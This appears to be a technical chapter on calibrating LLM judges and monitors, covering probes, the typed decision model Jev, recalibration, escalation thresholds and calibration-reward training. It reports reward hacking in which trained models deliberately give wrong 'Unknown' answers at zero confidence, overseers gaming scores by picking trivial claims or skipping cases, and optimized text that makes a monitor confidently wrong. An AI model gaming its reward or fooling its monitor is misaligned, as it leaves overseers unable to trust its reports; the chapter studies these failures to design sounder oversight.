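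The user can also estimate a judge's confidence from how often its answers agree, by running it ten times with enough randomness for the answers to vary and counting the verdicts. Seven "yes" verdicts give a credence of 0.7. This averages over different lines of reasoning, which a single verdict token can't do, but it takes ten times as much compute. If the judge answers "yes" 70% of the time in the long run, an estimate from ten samples will typically be off by about 0.14. Taking more samples reduces this noise but can't correct an error that all the samples share, so even a unanimous verdict can be wrong.

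A probe can estimate the chance that a judge's verdict is right from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to its next token. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the list of activations at one position. To fit $w$ and $b$ without changing the judge, one collects verdicts, labels each one right or wrong, and minimizes the Brier score of $\hat{y}$ against the labels. If the verdict is "bad" and the probe's estimate is 0.8, that means a credence of 0.2 that the judged output is good.

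*Calibrating LLM Judges* compares these methods on judges that reason before choosing between two answers. The table gives the range of ECE across six judges; lower is better.

| Test set | Written number | Agreement of ten samples | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (same source as the probe's training data) | 0.074–0.213 | 0.109–0.261 | 0.018–0.075 |
| Human preference (same source) | 0.120–0.195 | 0.065–0.310 | 0.039–0.093 |
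| JudgeBench (new and hard) | 0.107–0.263 | 0.105–0.259 | 0.048–0.135 |
| RewardBench (new and easier) | 0.007–0.078 | 0.031–0.249 | 0.067–0.190 |

The probe did best on the first three sets for nearly every judge. On RewardBench it was usually the worst, because its estimates were too cautious for an easy test. Written numbers did well on RewardBench partly by luck. A judge that writes "95%" for every question looks calibrated on a test where it gets 95% right, and badly overconfident on a harder one.

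Gulati and Wunder compared the verdict-token probability with a different probe, a small neural network that reads 32 selected parts of the model. They measured what share of wrong answers to mathematics problems a reviewer would catch by checking the 5% of answers with the lowest scores. The reviewer would catch more with the probe in all six tests, by between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points. AUROC can hide this kind of advantage because it averages over every possible amount of review, not just 5%. For Qwen2.5 on one set of problems, the AUROC was 0.858 for the probe and 0.873 for the token probability, a difference that could be chance, yet the reviewer would catch 40% of the errors with the probe and 31% with the token probability.

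When Gulati and Wunder trained the probe on one mathematics dataset and used it on the other, its AUROC fell in all six tests, by 0.04 to 0.27, and the plain token score beat it in five. The two datasets also differed in numerical precision and permitted answer length, so the change in mathematics may not be the only cause of the drop. But an overseer's circumstances often change in several ways at once, and a probe needs new labels each time.

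### Typed decision models

On September 15, 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text. The user supplies material, such as a conversation or a log, and a set of questions with fixed answer options. Jev accepts yes/no questions, choices among up to 255 options, and ratings on a scale of 2 to 10 described levels. It answers all the questions in one request, each independently of the others. Tang and Zheng call systems with this interface typed decision models. OpenAI now has a Decisions API that works similarly.

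TypeSafe has not published Jev's size, architecture, training data or training reward, so outsiders can't check whether its probabilities come from something like the verdict-token formula. TypeSafe calls the training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" and describes Jev as "neither small nor an LLM". It also publishes no results on public benchmarks. According to Tang and Zheng, TypeSafe's own evaluations compare Jev with the average answer of two frontier models, which can reveal disagreement with those models but not mistakes they share with Jev.

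Jev is cheap and fast. It costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and most independent tests found typical response times of 0.15 to 0.45 seconds. But its probabilities come in steps of 0.01, and Rafe and Das's study of road-crash reports found no zeros in 2.4 million answers. A monitor built on Jev therefore can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000.

Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers from the nine days after the release and found no sign that the typed interface itself improves accuracy. In the closest comparison, Ren and colleagues trained a typed version and a written-answer version of the same 4-billion-parameter model. The typed version had an AUROC of 0.972, and the written-answer version had 0.950 when read through its token probabilities. After a simple correction, the two had the same ECE. Jev also trails the best models as a judge, scoring 14.6 points below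 GPT-6 Astra on JudgeBench.

Deußer and colleagues reached a similar result on calibration. They sent identical questions to Jev, which was built for calibration, and to the two open-weight models, for which they used an older method, reading the probabilities of the verdict tokens. Averaged over 33 datasets, the ECE was 0.074 for Jev, 0.075 for Qwen and 0.184 for Gemma. Qwen, a strong general model, was about as well calibrated on average as Jev, while the weaker Gemma was far worse.

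The average hides large differences between kinds of question. Jev's multiple-choice probabilities had a median ECE of 0.028 across datasets. When Deußer and colleagues instead asked many yes/no questions about one text, such as whether it expressed each of 28 emotions, Jev's average probability of "yes" was 0.209, while the true rate was 0.041. On 116 messages, some containing prompt injections (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model), Jev had an excellent AUROC of 0.982, but a threshold of 0.5 caught only half of the attacks.

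### Tests with known probabilities and stated rules

Most calibration tests can only compare probabilities with outcomes, averaged over many cases. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently*, used questions whose right probability can be calculated exactly. One text describes someone drawing a token at random from a bag of 20, 12 of them red, so the right probability of red is 0.6. They asked a yes/no question about each color, and also one multiple-choice question covering all four colors. The table shows the average distance from the right probability for 5 of the 13 systems tested.

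| System | Yes/no questions | Multiple-choice question |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna (OpenAI) | 0.001 | 0.161 |
| jev-1.13 | 0.034 | 0.210 |
| jev-1.14 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| d1 | 0.136 | 0.224 |
| d1-ultra | 0.056 | 0.071 |

Zhou and colleagues also turned the probabilities into decisions at five thresholds and counted how often these differed from the decisions the right probabilities would give. Across three kinds of task, 0.1% of the decisions based on yes/no answers from OpenAI's gpt-6-luna were wrong, compared with 16.5% of those based on its multiple-choice answers. Ignoring the text and giving every option the same probability led to 13.9% wrong decisions.

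Measurements can also become outdated. Jev's multiple-choice error fell from 0.210 to 0.037 between versions 1.13 and 1.14. For d1-ultra, yes/no was the more accurate format in the first run, but multiple choice was more accurate in a run about 11 days later, even though the model's name hadn't changed. These tasks only require a model to divide numbers stated in the text, so the results are little evidence of how well it would judge difficult work. But if a system's probabilities are wrong when the answer is a simple fraction, they are unlikely to be calibrated when it judges a proof.

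*Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) uses test items whose correct labels follow from stated rules, such as a rule for the priority of a support ticket. Rewording the same rule changed Jev's accuracy by up to 24 points. Jev was underconfident on the main tests, and its confidence didn't always follow the evidence. When the researchers removed the line that decided between two priority levels, Jev still gave one of them an average probability of 0.89.

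Underconfidence can ruin decisions when one kind of error is worse than the other. In one test, a missed phishing email counted as much as 20 false alarms, so the best policy was to flag any email with a probability of phishing above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev gave nearly all the legitimate emails a higher probability than that, so following its probabilities meant flagging 498 of 500 emails, though only about half were phishing.

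### Jev as a detector of alignment failures

In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to an overseer's job. They collected 7,193 cases by running small open models on 44 benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). On the 31 benchmarks where it applied, Jev answered one plain question about whether the response showed the behavior, and its median AUROC was 0.886. On one set of jailbreak responses, Jev agreed with human labels about as well as the benchmark's own GPT-4o-mini scorer did. Over the 19 benchmarks that use a paid model as judge, Jev cost one sixty-third as much in total as those judges.

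The ECE was 0.047 with all the benchmarks pooled. When each benchmark was measured separately, the median ECE was 0.168, while sampling noise alone would have produced about 0.074. Pooling can lower the ECE because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, if a model reports 0.5 for every case on two benchmarks of equal size, and the true rates are 30% and 70%, its pooled calibration is perfect even though it is off by 0.2 on each. Jev's average probability on a benchmark missed the true rate by a median of 0.125. Jev still ranked cases well, with a median AUROC of 0.905 in this part of the analysis.

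People nearly always use an overseer in one setting, comparable to a single benchmark. Someone who screens one company's coding agent doesn't benefit if the overseer's errors on that agent are offset by opposite errors on another company's chatbot, so 0.168 is the more relevant number.

Guo and colleagues also found evidence for keeping probabilities instead of turning them into verdicts early. On ten benchmarks, they split the judgment into several questions, converted each answer to yes or no at a threshold of 0.5, and combined the results. On nine of the ten, this method ranked cases worse than the best single question with its probability kept, with a median AUROC loss of 0.137. The two methods also used different questions, so the conversion to verdicts may not explain the whole loss.

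### Recalibration with labelled data

If a judge's probabilities are consistently wrong, labelled examples can correct them. Suppose a judge gives 400 labelled outputs a 0.9 probability of being good, but only 300 of them are. That is 75%, so from now on the user reads the judge's 0.9 as 0.75.

A separate correction for every possible credence would need a lot of data. Temperature scaling uses a single number $T$, chosen to give the best score on the labelled examples:

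$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

With $T = 2$, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a credence of 0.9 becomes 0.75. A credence of 0.99 becomes about 0.91, and 0.5 doesn't change. Values of $T$ above 1 correct overconfidence, and values below 1 correct underconfidence. The order of the credences stays the same, so the AUROC does too.

Recalibration can work well. In the crash-report study, it cut the calibration error on new cases by a factor of 3.3. Tang and Zheng also describe a comparison by Ibrahim and Zaki on social-science labelling, in which Jev was better calibrated than the written confidence of most language models, though three did better. Some cheap models also became better calibrated than Jev after they were recalibrated with a single fitted temperature.

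A recalibrated credence can become wrong when the share of good outputs changes. The judge in this example gives 0.9 to 60% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. If a weaker policy produces 100 good outputs and 900 bad ones, 60 good outputs and 180 bad ones get 0.9. The recalibrated credence is still 0.75, but only 25% of these outputs are good, even though the judge tells good outputs from bad ones as well as before.

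If the user knows the new base rate, Bayes' rule gives the repair:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{new base-rate odds}}{\text{old base-rate odds}}$$

The old odds are 3 to 1. The base-rate odds were 1 to 1 and are now 1 to 9, so the new odds are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. This assumes that good and bad outputs each look the same to the judge as before. Training a policy breaks that assumption, because it changes what the bad outputs look like as well as how many outputs are good.

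Without labels, software can try to infer the new base rate from the judge's own scores. Guo and colleagues tried this with Jev, and it lowered F1, a score between 0 and 1 that penalizes both missed failures and false alarms. The median F1 was 0.706 with a threshold of 0.5 and fell to between 0.571 and 0.690 after correcting for the inferred base rate. Choosing a new threshold with only ten labelled cases raised the median to 0.793, but on the benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels, this method lowered F1 by 0.025.

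A correction fitted to one question may also fail on another. Sharma and colleagues found that the same model can be miscalibrated in different directions on different questions, so each question needs its own correction. Zhou and colleagues tested a correction that needs no labels, in which the user rebuilds a multiple-choice answer from separate yes/no answers. It reduced the error of 10 of the 13 systems on the bags of tokens but increased it for 5 systems on questions about human judgments.

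### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

The main practical use of credences is to accept the judge's decision when its credence is far from 0.5 and pass the rest to a stronger model or a person. In the test on alignment failures, keeping the half of Jev's decisions with credences furthest from 0.5 raised the median accuracy from 0.793 to 0.933. Deußer and colleagues found the same pattern on ANLI, a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another. Jev was right 73.9% of the time overall and 86.9% of the time on its most confident half. A weak judge gains less, and the most confident half of Gemma's answers on ANLI were only 63.2% correct.

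Escalating uncertain cases to a second judge requires only a good ranking, so calibration matters less than how well the second judge handles those cases. Among the studies that Tang and Zheng reviewed, Li and colleagues sent Jev's uncertain judgments to GPT-6. The combination scored 92.5, compared with 93.1 for GPT-6 alone, at 57% of the cost. But a second judge helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first judge's. Escalation was much less successful when Rao and Callison-Burch graded texts against detailed criteria, gaining at most 1.5 points over the best single judge. In the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, other language-model judges repeated its mistake in 96% of their verdicts.

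Gulati and Wunder give an exact formula for the errors that remain after review. If a share $\pi$ of all outputs is wrong, reviewers check a share $b$, and those checks cover a share $R$ of the errors, then the error rate among the outputs nobody checked is

$$\pi\,\frac{1-R}{1-b}$$

Gemma 3, one of the models tested, got 6.1% of its answers wrong on school mathematics problems. When the 5% of answers with the lowest scores were reviewed, the probe caught 48.7% of the errors and left an error rate of 3.3% among the rest. The verdict-token probability caught 26.3% and left 4.7%. So even with the probe, more than half of the wrong answers scored too high to be reviewed.

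### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A user may want more than a threshold that seemed to work last time. The guarantee in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* comes from counting errors on labelled cases. Say the tolerable error rate is 10%. For each candidate threshold, the user counts the $m$ labelled cases the judge would decide and the $w$ errors among them. The observed rate $w/m$ could be low by luck, so the method uses an upper bound introduced by Clopper and Pearson in 1934. The bound is the error rate $r$ at which a result this good would be a 1-in-20 event:

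$$\Pr\bigl(\text{at most } w \text{ errors in } m \text{ cases} \mid r\bigr) = 0.05$$

With 4 errors in 100 decisions the bound is about 8.9%, and with 5 errors it is about 10.2%. A threshold that yields 100 decisions can therefore have at most 4 errors and still meet the 10% target. Among the thresholds that meet it, the user picks the one that lets the judge decide the most cases.

The full method has two thresholds, one for the judge's initial verdict and one for its verdict after a web search. It measures uncertainty from the probabilities of the verdict tokens. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* reports tests with four small judges, two answering models and four sets of factual questions. The average error rate stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations. At a target of 20%, searching raised the share of cases one judge could decide from 7% to 82%.

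Tighter targets sharply reduced the share of cases the judges could decide. At a 5% target, they could decide 3% to 21% of cases on the easiest set of questions and almost none on the two hardest. The guarantee held for every judge, but for the weak ones this was largely because they abstained.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a similar guarantee for agreement with human preferences. Their method starts with a cheap judge and moves to a stronger one only when the current judge's confidence is too low. On a subset of human comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while deciding almost 80% of the cases, even with much cheaper models such as Mistral-7B. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* points out that this framework assumes higher confidence always means a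 lower risk of disagreeing with people, which may not be true of a real judge.

Guarantees like these require that the labelled cases and the new ones be independent draws from the same source, and that the labels be right. In the main experiments of *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, another language model decided whether each answer matched the reference, so the guarantee covers agreement with that model. Web search results also change over time, but errors stayed below the targets in a repeat about three months later.

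The proof also assumes that the thresholds are fixed in advance. Someone who tries many and keeps the best will sometimes pick one that was just lucky. The standard remedy, a Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% risk of failure by the number of attempts, so certification requires more decisions. To certify an error rate below 5% at a single fixed threshold, a judge needs 59 decisions without a mistake. If the user searches over 1,000 values for each of two thresholds, there are a million pairs, and the judge needs 328. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* includes this stricter version as an option, but its main results use the uncorrected search.

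### Why confident misses escape

A confident miss is a bad output that the overseer passes with high confidence, so nothing triggers a further check. Selective judging doesn't remove these errors. In the Jev test, the confident half of the decisions was 93.3% accurate, so about 1 in 15 disagreed with the label, though Guo and colleagues examined these disagreements and found that some of the labels were wrong. The guarantees also allow for confident misses. With a 5% error target and 10,000 accepted decisions, 500 can be wrong, and they may all involve the same kind of output or the most harmful kind.

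A fixed error rate may be acceptable when the errors are accidents. But if a policy learns from the overseer's judgments, the error rate can rise, because training makes whatever the overseer rates highly more common, including bad answers. Suppose one style of bad answer always gets a credence of 0.99, and 1% of outputs use it when the user sets the threshold. If training raises that share to 30%, the overseer still accepts all of those answers, and its average confidence may even rise. The guarantee on the error rate no longer applies, and the user can't detect this from the credences.

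Deliberate attacks can easily cause confident misses. Tang and Zheng describe an experiment in which Xu added text to Jev's input that left the correct answer unchanged. Neutral text changed 2.2% of Jev's initially correct decisions, while text optimized to mislead Jev changed 61.4%. With the misleading text, 45% of the initially correct decisions ended with a probability of at least 0.7 on a wrong option, so a rule that escalates only cases below 0.7 would have missed all of them.

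Finding such errors requires checks that don't depend on the overseer's confidence. One option is to label a random sample of the outputs it has accepted. If 1% of accepted outputs are bad, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad output.

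## Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities after training. A developer can also train the model to state better probabilities, but the usual reward for reasoning models doesn't do this. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model writes "Paris, 95% confident" and Paris is right, the reward is 1, and it would also be 1 if the model had written "20% confident". Because the reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, it provides no training signal about which number to write.

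The same reward can make other readouts of the model's confidence worse. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has 40%. A model that gives A with probability $s$ and B otherwise has an expected reward of $0.6s + 0.4(1-s) = 0.4 + 0.2s$, which is highest at $s = 1$. Training therefore pushes the model to answer A every time. Its token probability for A and the agreement among its repeated samples both approach 100%, even though A still has a 60% chance of being right.

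### A Brier penalty on the stated confidence

Damani and colleagues call their alternative reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). For each question, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with that answer, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. A checker compares the answer with a reference, and the model earns 1 or 0 for correctness minus the Brier penalty:

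$$R = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here is how four sampled responses to one question would score:

| Answer | Confidence | Reward | Difference from group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.8 | 0.96 | +0.80 |
| right | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.59 |
| wrong | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.41 |
| wrong | 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.97 |

Training makes the right answers more likely, especially the confident one, and discourages the confident wrong answer much more than the hesitant one. The actual runs sampled 32 responses per question. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward stayed small.

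### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, in two runs. One run used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without all the evidence it needed. The other run used 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested each trained model on new questions of the same kind ("in distribution") and on five or six other datasets ("out of distribution").

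The main comparison was the same model trained with the 1/0 reward and asked for its confidence afterwards. A second copy of the 7B model was also trained as a classifier to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right. In the table, each cell gives accuracy, then ECE, then AUROC.

| Method | HotpotQA | Other datasets | Mathematics | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7%, 0.53, 0.54 | 53.3%, 0.40, 0.54 | 56.1%, 0.39, 0.56 | 47.8%, 0.45, 0.53 |
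| RLVR | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.50 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.50 | 72.9%, 0.26, 0.47 | 52.5%, 0.49, 0.52 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0%, 0.07, 0.66 | 53.9%, 0.24, 0.58 | 72.9%, 0.10, 0.78 | 52.5%, 0.33, 0.55 |
| RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.69 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.68 | 72.7%, 0.10, 0.67 | 50.9%, 0.25, 0.60 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy on its training tasks, and it made the model's stated confidence far more useful. The RLVR model gave a confidence of 90% or more nearly every time, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

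The classifier is the most relevant comparison for overseers because it is a separate model judging finished answers. On mathematics it matched RLCR's calibration and ranked answers better. It transferred less well to new subjects, but RLCR was also poorly calibrated there. Its ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 means that its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on average.

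Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from having the model analyze its uncertainty. When the RLVR model also had to write this analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09. The effect varied between models. With OLMo-2-7B, the ECE was 0.38 after RLVR and 0.09 after RLCR, but with Qwen3-8B it was 0.36 and 0.23.

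Another variant was first trained to imitate uncertainty analyses from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, on 500 mathematics problems. This gave the best calibration of all but cut accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%. The model often worked out the right answer and then put a seemingly random number in the answer field. Adding a one-line instruction to the prompt not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

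### When a deliberate error pays

Adding a calibration term to a reward creates a risk, because a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking.

Under RLCR it doesn't pay. If the model's best answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model reports $p$ honestly, it can expect $p$ for correctness minus a Brier penalty of $p(1-p)$:

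$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This is never negative, and a deliberate error at zero confidence earns exactly 0. Now suppose a developer wants better calibration and doubles the Brier penalty. Honest effort then earns

$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$$

At $p = 0.3$ this is −0.12, so the deliberate error scores higher. At $p = 0.8$ honest effort scores 0.48, so the model should still try. A model trained this way would keep answering easy questions and give up on those where its chance of being right is below one half. In general, when the Brier penalty has a weight $k$ above 1, the model scores higher by giving up whenever $p$ is below $1 - 1/k$. By choosing $k$, the developer therefore sets an abstention threshold, perhaps without meaning to.

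### A test at zero confidence

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe. They allow any reward scheme that pays $f(c)$ for a right answer with stated confidence $c$ and $g(c)$ for a wrong one, and they require three properties:

- Interpretability: $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, so confidence helps when the answer is right and hurts when it is wrong.
- Proper scoring: for any chance $p$ of being right, reporting $c = p$ gives the highest expected reward.
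- Best effort: the expected reward of an honest model, $E(p) = p\,f(p) + (1-p)\,g(p)$, rises with $p$, so the model always gains by being more likely to be right.

Their theorem covers the weak form of these conditions, which permits ties. For smooth $f$ and $g$, a scheme qualifies exactly when there is a function $m(c) \ge 0$ such that

$$f'(c) = (1-c)\,m(c), \qquad g'(c) = -c\,m(c), \qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

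If $f$ or $g$ is undefined at 0, its limit there is used instead. When $m$ is positive everywhere, the strict form also holds. The function $m$ is the same weighting of decision thresholds that generates every proper score, so only the comparison at zero confidence is new.

The reason is short. Differentiating $E$ gives $f(p) - g(p)$ plus two more terms, $p\,f'(p)$ and $(1-p)\,g'(p)$, which cancel because of the formulas above. So $E$ rises wherever a right answer pays more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises, the gap between them is smallest at zero confidence. If a right answer is worth at least as much as a wrong one there, it is everywhere. (Interpretability turns out to follow from proper scoring, so in practice a designer has two things to check.)

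| Scheme | Right answer | Wrong answer | At zero confidence, right vs. wrong | Resists hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $1$ | $0$ | 1 vs. 0 | Yes, but ignores confidence |
| RLCR | $1-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | 0 vs. 0 | Yes |
| RLCR, double penalty | $1-2(1-c)^2$ | $-2c^2$ | −1 vs. 0 | No |
| Brier score alone | $-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | −1 vs. 0 | No |
| Correctness plus log score | $1+\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | −∞ vs. 0 | No |
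| Log score alone | $\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | −∞ vs. 0 | No |
| Brier-log hybrid | $c$ | $c+\ln(1-c)$ | 0 vs. 0 | Yes |

Averaging the wrong-answer penalties of Kalai and colleagues over all thresholds gives the hybrid rule. Adding a fixed bonus for correctness, however large, can't make the logarithmic score fully safe, because its penalty for a right answer at zero confidence is infinite. A developer can still use the logarithmic score by shrinking the penalty and forbidding confidences very close to 0.

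RLCR only just passes, because right and wrong answers earn the same reward at zero confidence. The model therefore has little incentive to try very hard questions. Raising its chance of being right from zero to 10% increases the expected reward by only 0.01. Halving the Brier penalty would raise that gain to 0.055 but weaken the incentive to be calibrated.

### Hacking in actual training runs

The incentive doesn't guarantee the behavior, since the model has to try it during training before it can be reinforced. Damani and colleagues observed it in an artificial task, in which a model was shown up to five random draws from five options and predicted the next. The prompt allowed an answer of −1 with confidence 0. With the logarithmic score, the model chose this nearly every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. With the Brier score, it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA,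 however, the model trained with the logarithmic version kept answering and scored 59.5%, slightly below RLCR's 62.1%.

Tan and colleagues then found hacking on ordinary datasets. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training with different rewards. The first three columns cover HotpotQA questions with all, half or none of the relevant paragraphs, and the last covers the easiest third of DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems.

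| Reward | All evidence | Half | None | DeepMath, easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| RLCR, double penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 33.1% |

With the double penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth where the model had all the evidence and by more than half where it had none, as the formula predicts. In the last training batch, the model attempted one question eight times. It answered "Hog" twice, with confidences of 60 and 70 out of 100, both above the break-even point of 50. The other six times, it wrote "Unknown" or something similar with a confidence of 0.

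On an easier mathematics dataset, the double penalty did no visible harm, even on the hardest third of the problems, which the model got right only about 32% of the time. Results for other models were also mixed. On HotpotQA questions with no evidence, Gemma 4 E2B abstained 67% of the time with the double penalty and 0.3% with the correctness-only reward, but adding the logarithmic score didn't reduce its accuracy. Qwen3-4B exploited the double penalty on HotpotQA but not on DeepMath. All of these models are small, and a stronger one might exploit it more reliably. Damani and colleagues suspect that both model size and the data matter.

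Passing the theorem's test also doesn't guarantee good accuracy. The Brier-log hybrid lost 20 points on the easy DeepMath problems. On the HotpotQA questions with no evidence, Qwen3-4B abstained 25% of the time and had 18.9% accuracy when trained with RLCR, compared with 6% and 21.3% when trained for correctness only. The very small reward for attempting an answer at low $p$ may be part of the reason.

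Answering "Unknown" counts as hacking here, even though a user may want that answer, because the task was to give the best available guess and a model that stops guessing can no longer learn from its correct guesses. Developers may miss the problem because calibration figures look excellent throughout. Gemma trained on the logarithmic score alone had an ECE of 0.005 and an accuracy of zero. Overall accuracy can also hide the problem if gains on easy questions outweigh losses on hard ones, so developers need to check accuracy separately at each level of difficulty.

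In other failed runs, Qwen2.5-3B's confidence settled near 10 on a scale of 0 to 100, while its written analysis expressed certainty. The model had probably read the scale as 0 to 10, and low numbers happened to get higher rewards early in training because the model was often wrong. Repeating the runs mostly removed the problem. Checking that the analysis agrees with the number would catch it.

### Rewards that favor caution or confidence

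Safe schemes can still differ in which mistakes they punish more. RLCR punishes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. When the right confidence is 0.7, reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Under the Brier-log hybrid, reporting 0.9 lowers it by 0.130 and reporting 0.5 by 0.047. A perfect learner would report 0.7 under both schemes, but a model that is unsure of its chances of being correct has reason to err on the low side under the hybrid.

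Tan and colleagues built a range of schemes between correctness only, at the overconfident end, and the hybrid, at the cautious end. Their "Overconfidence" schemes put more of the weight $m$ on low thresholds, and their "Underconfidence" schemes put more on high ones. Across models and datasets, the trained models roughly followed this order. With Gemma on HotpotQA, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 59 points under correctness only, by 39 under the most extreme Overconfidence scheme, and by 9 under a milder one. RLCR left the model 6 points underconfident, while the hybrid, which should have made it more cautious, left it 2 points overconfident.

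### Other training methods

One way to avoid reward hacking is to exclude the answer from the calibration reward. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained with RLVR and applied the Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53. The model had learned roughly how often it was right, but very little about which answers were right. When they applied the same reward to the whole response, accuracy fell to zero. They also tried giving a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know", which left the ECE at 0.31, because such a reward only teaches the model whether its chance of being right is above or below one threshold.

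Newer methods are variations on the earlier ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes DCPO, which optimizes the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens separately. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the RLCR reward and also uses the confidence that the model states while reasoning.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to several answers at once. For example, the model lists three possible diagnoses with a confidence for each, and its reward is the number of correct diagnoses minus the average Brier penalty. Because the penalty is averaged while correct answers are summed, each of the three answers carries only a third of the penalty it would have under RLCR, so deliberate errors score comfortably below honest attempts. On a medical dataset, a set of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate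 samples from an ordinary RLCR model. But the first diagnosis listed was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary model.

### When the model judges someone else's work

The hacking experiments trained models both to answer questions and to rate their own answers. But an overseer usually receives a finished output, and its credence doesn't change whether that output is correct. It can then lower its expected Brier loss only by reporting a more accurate probability, so the hack isn't available and the plain Brier score is safe without any reward for correctness.

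The format of the question still matters. If the overseer has to write a verdict and then its confidence in that verdict, it can choose which verdict its confidence is scored on. For example, if the grading program counts "unclear" as a wrong verdict, answering "unclear, confidence 0" earns a perfect Brier score on every case. Asking only for the probability that the output is good removes this option.

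The loophole also returns if the overseer decides which claims to assess. Suppose it reviews a proof and may pick any statement in it. An honest report has an expected Brier loss of about 0.01 on "the proof uses induction", with $p = 0.99$, and 0.24 on a doubtful lemma, with $p = 0.6$, so the overseer does best by assessing trivial claims. Adding RLCR's reward for correctness wouldn't help, because the expected combined reward, $p^2$, is 0.98 for the trivial claim and 0.36 for the lemma. The best-effort condition is harmful here because it rewards a higher chance of being right, which the overseer can get by choosing easier claims.

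Letting an overseer skip cases without penalty is just as bad, because every report has some expected loss and skipping has none. A fixed penalty of 0.16 for skipping would make the overseer skip only when its credence is between 0.2 and 0.8.

The simplest remedy is to have someone else choose the claims or to draw them at random. If the overseer has to choose, the developer can reward it for improving on a reference forecast, such as a weaker judge's credence $q$ recorded beforehand. The expected gain is then $(p-q)^2$, where $p$ is the overseer's credence. It is near zero for a claim both judges consider obvious, and 0.49 for a step the weaker judge put at 0.8 and the overseer correctly puts at 0.1. The scoring rule stays proper because the overseer's report can't affect the reference score.

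Judging also allows simpler training. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, point out that when the right label is known and the model outputs probabilities directly, ordinary gradient descent on a proper score is enough. Reinforcement learning can reach the same place by sampling an option $a$ and paying 1 or 0 for correctness minus the probability $p_a$ the model gave it. On average, the resulting update is exactly half a gradient step on the Brier score,

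$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c_a - p_a)\,\nabla \log p_a\bigr] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla \sum_a (p_a - c_a)^2$$

where $c_a$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Sampling only adds noise to this. Reinforcement learning is worth that price when the developer sees only the outcome of the option the model chose, or when the judge has to write out its reasoning before it gives a number.

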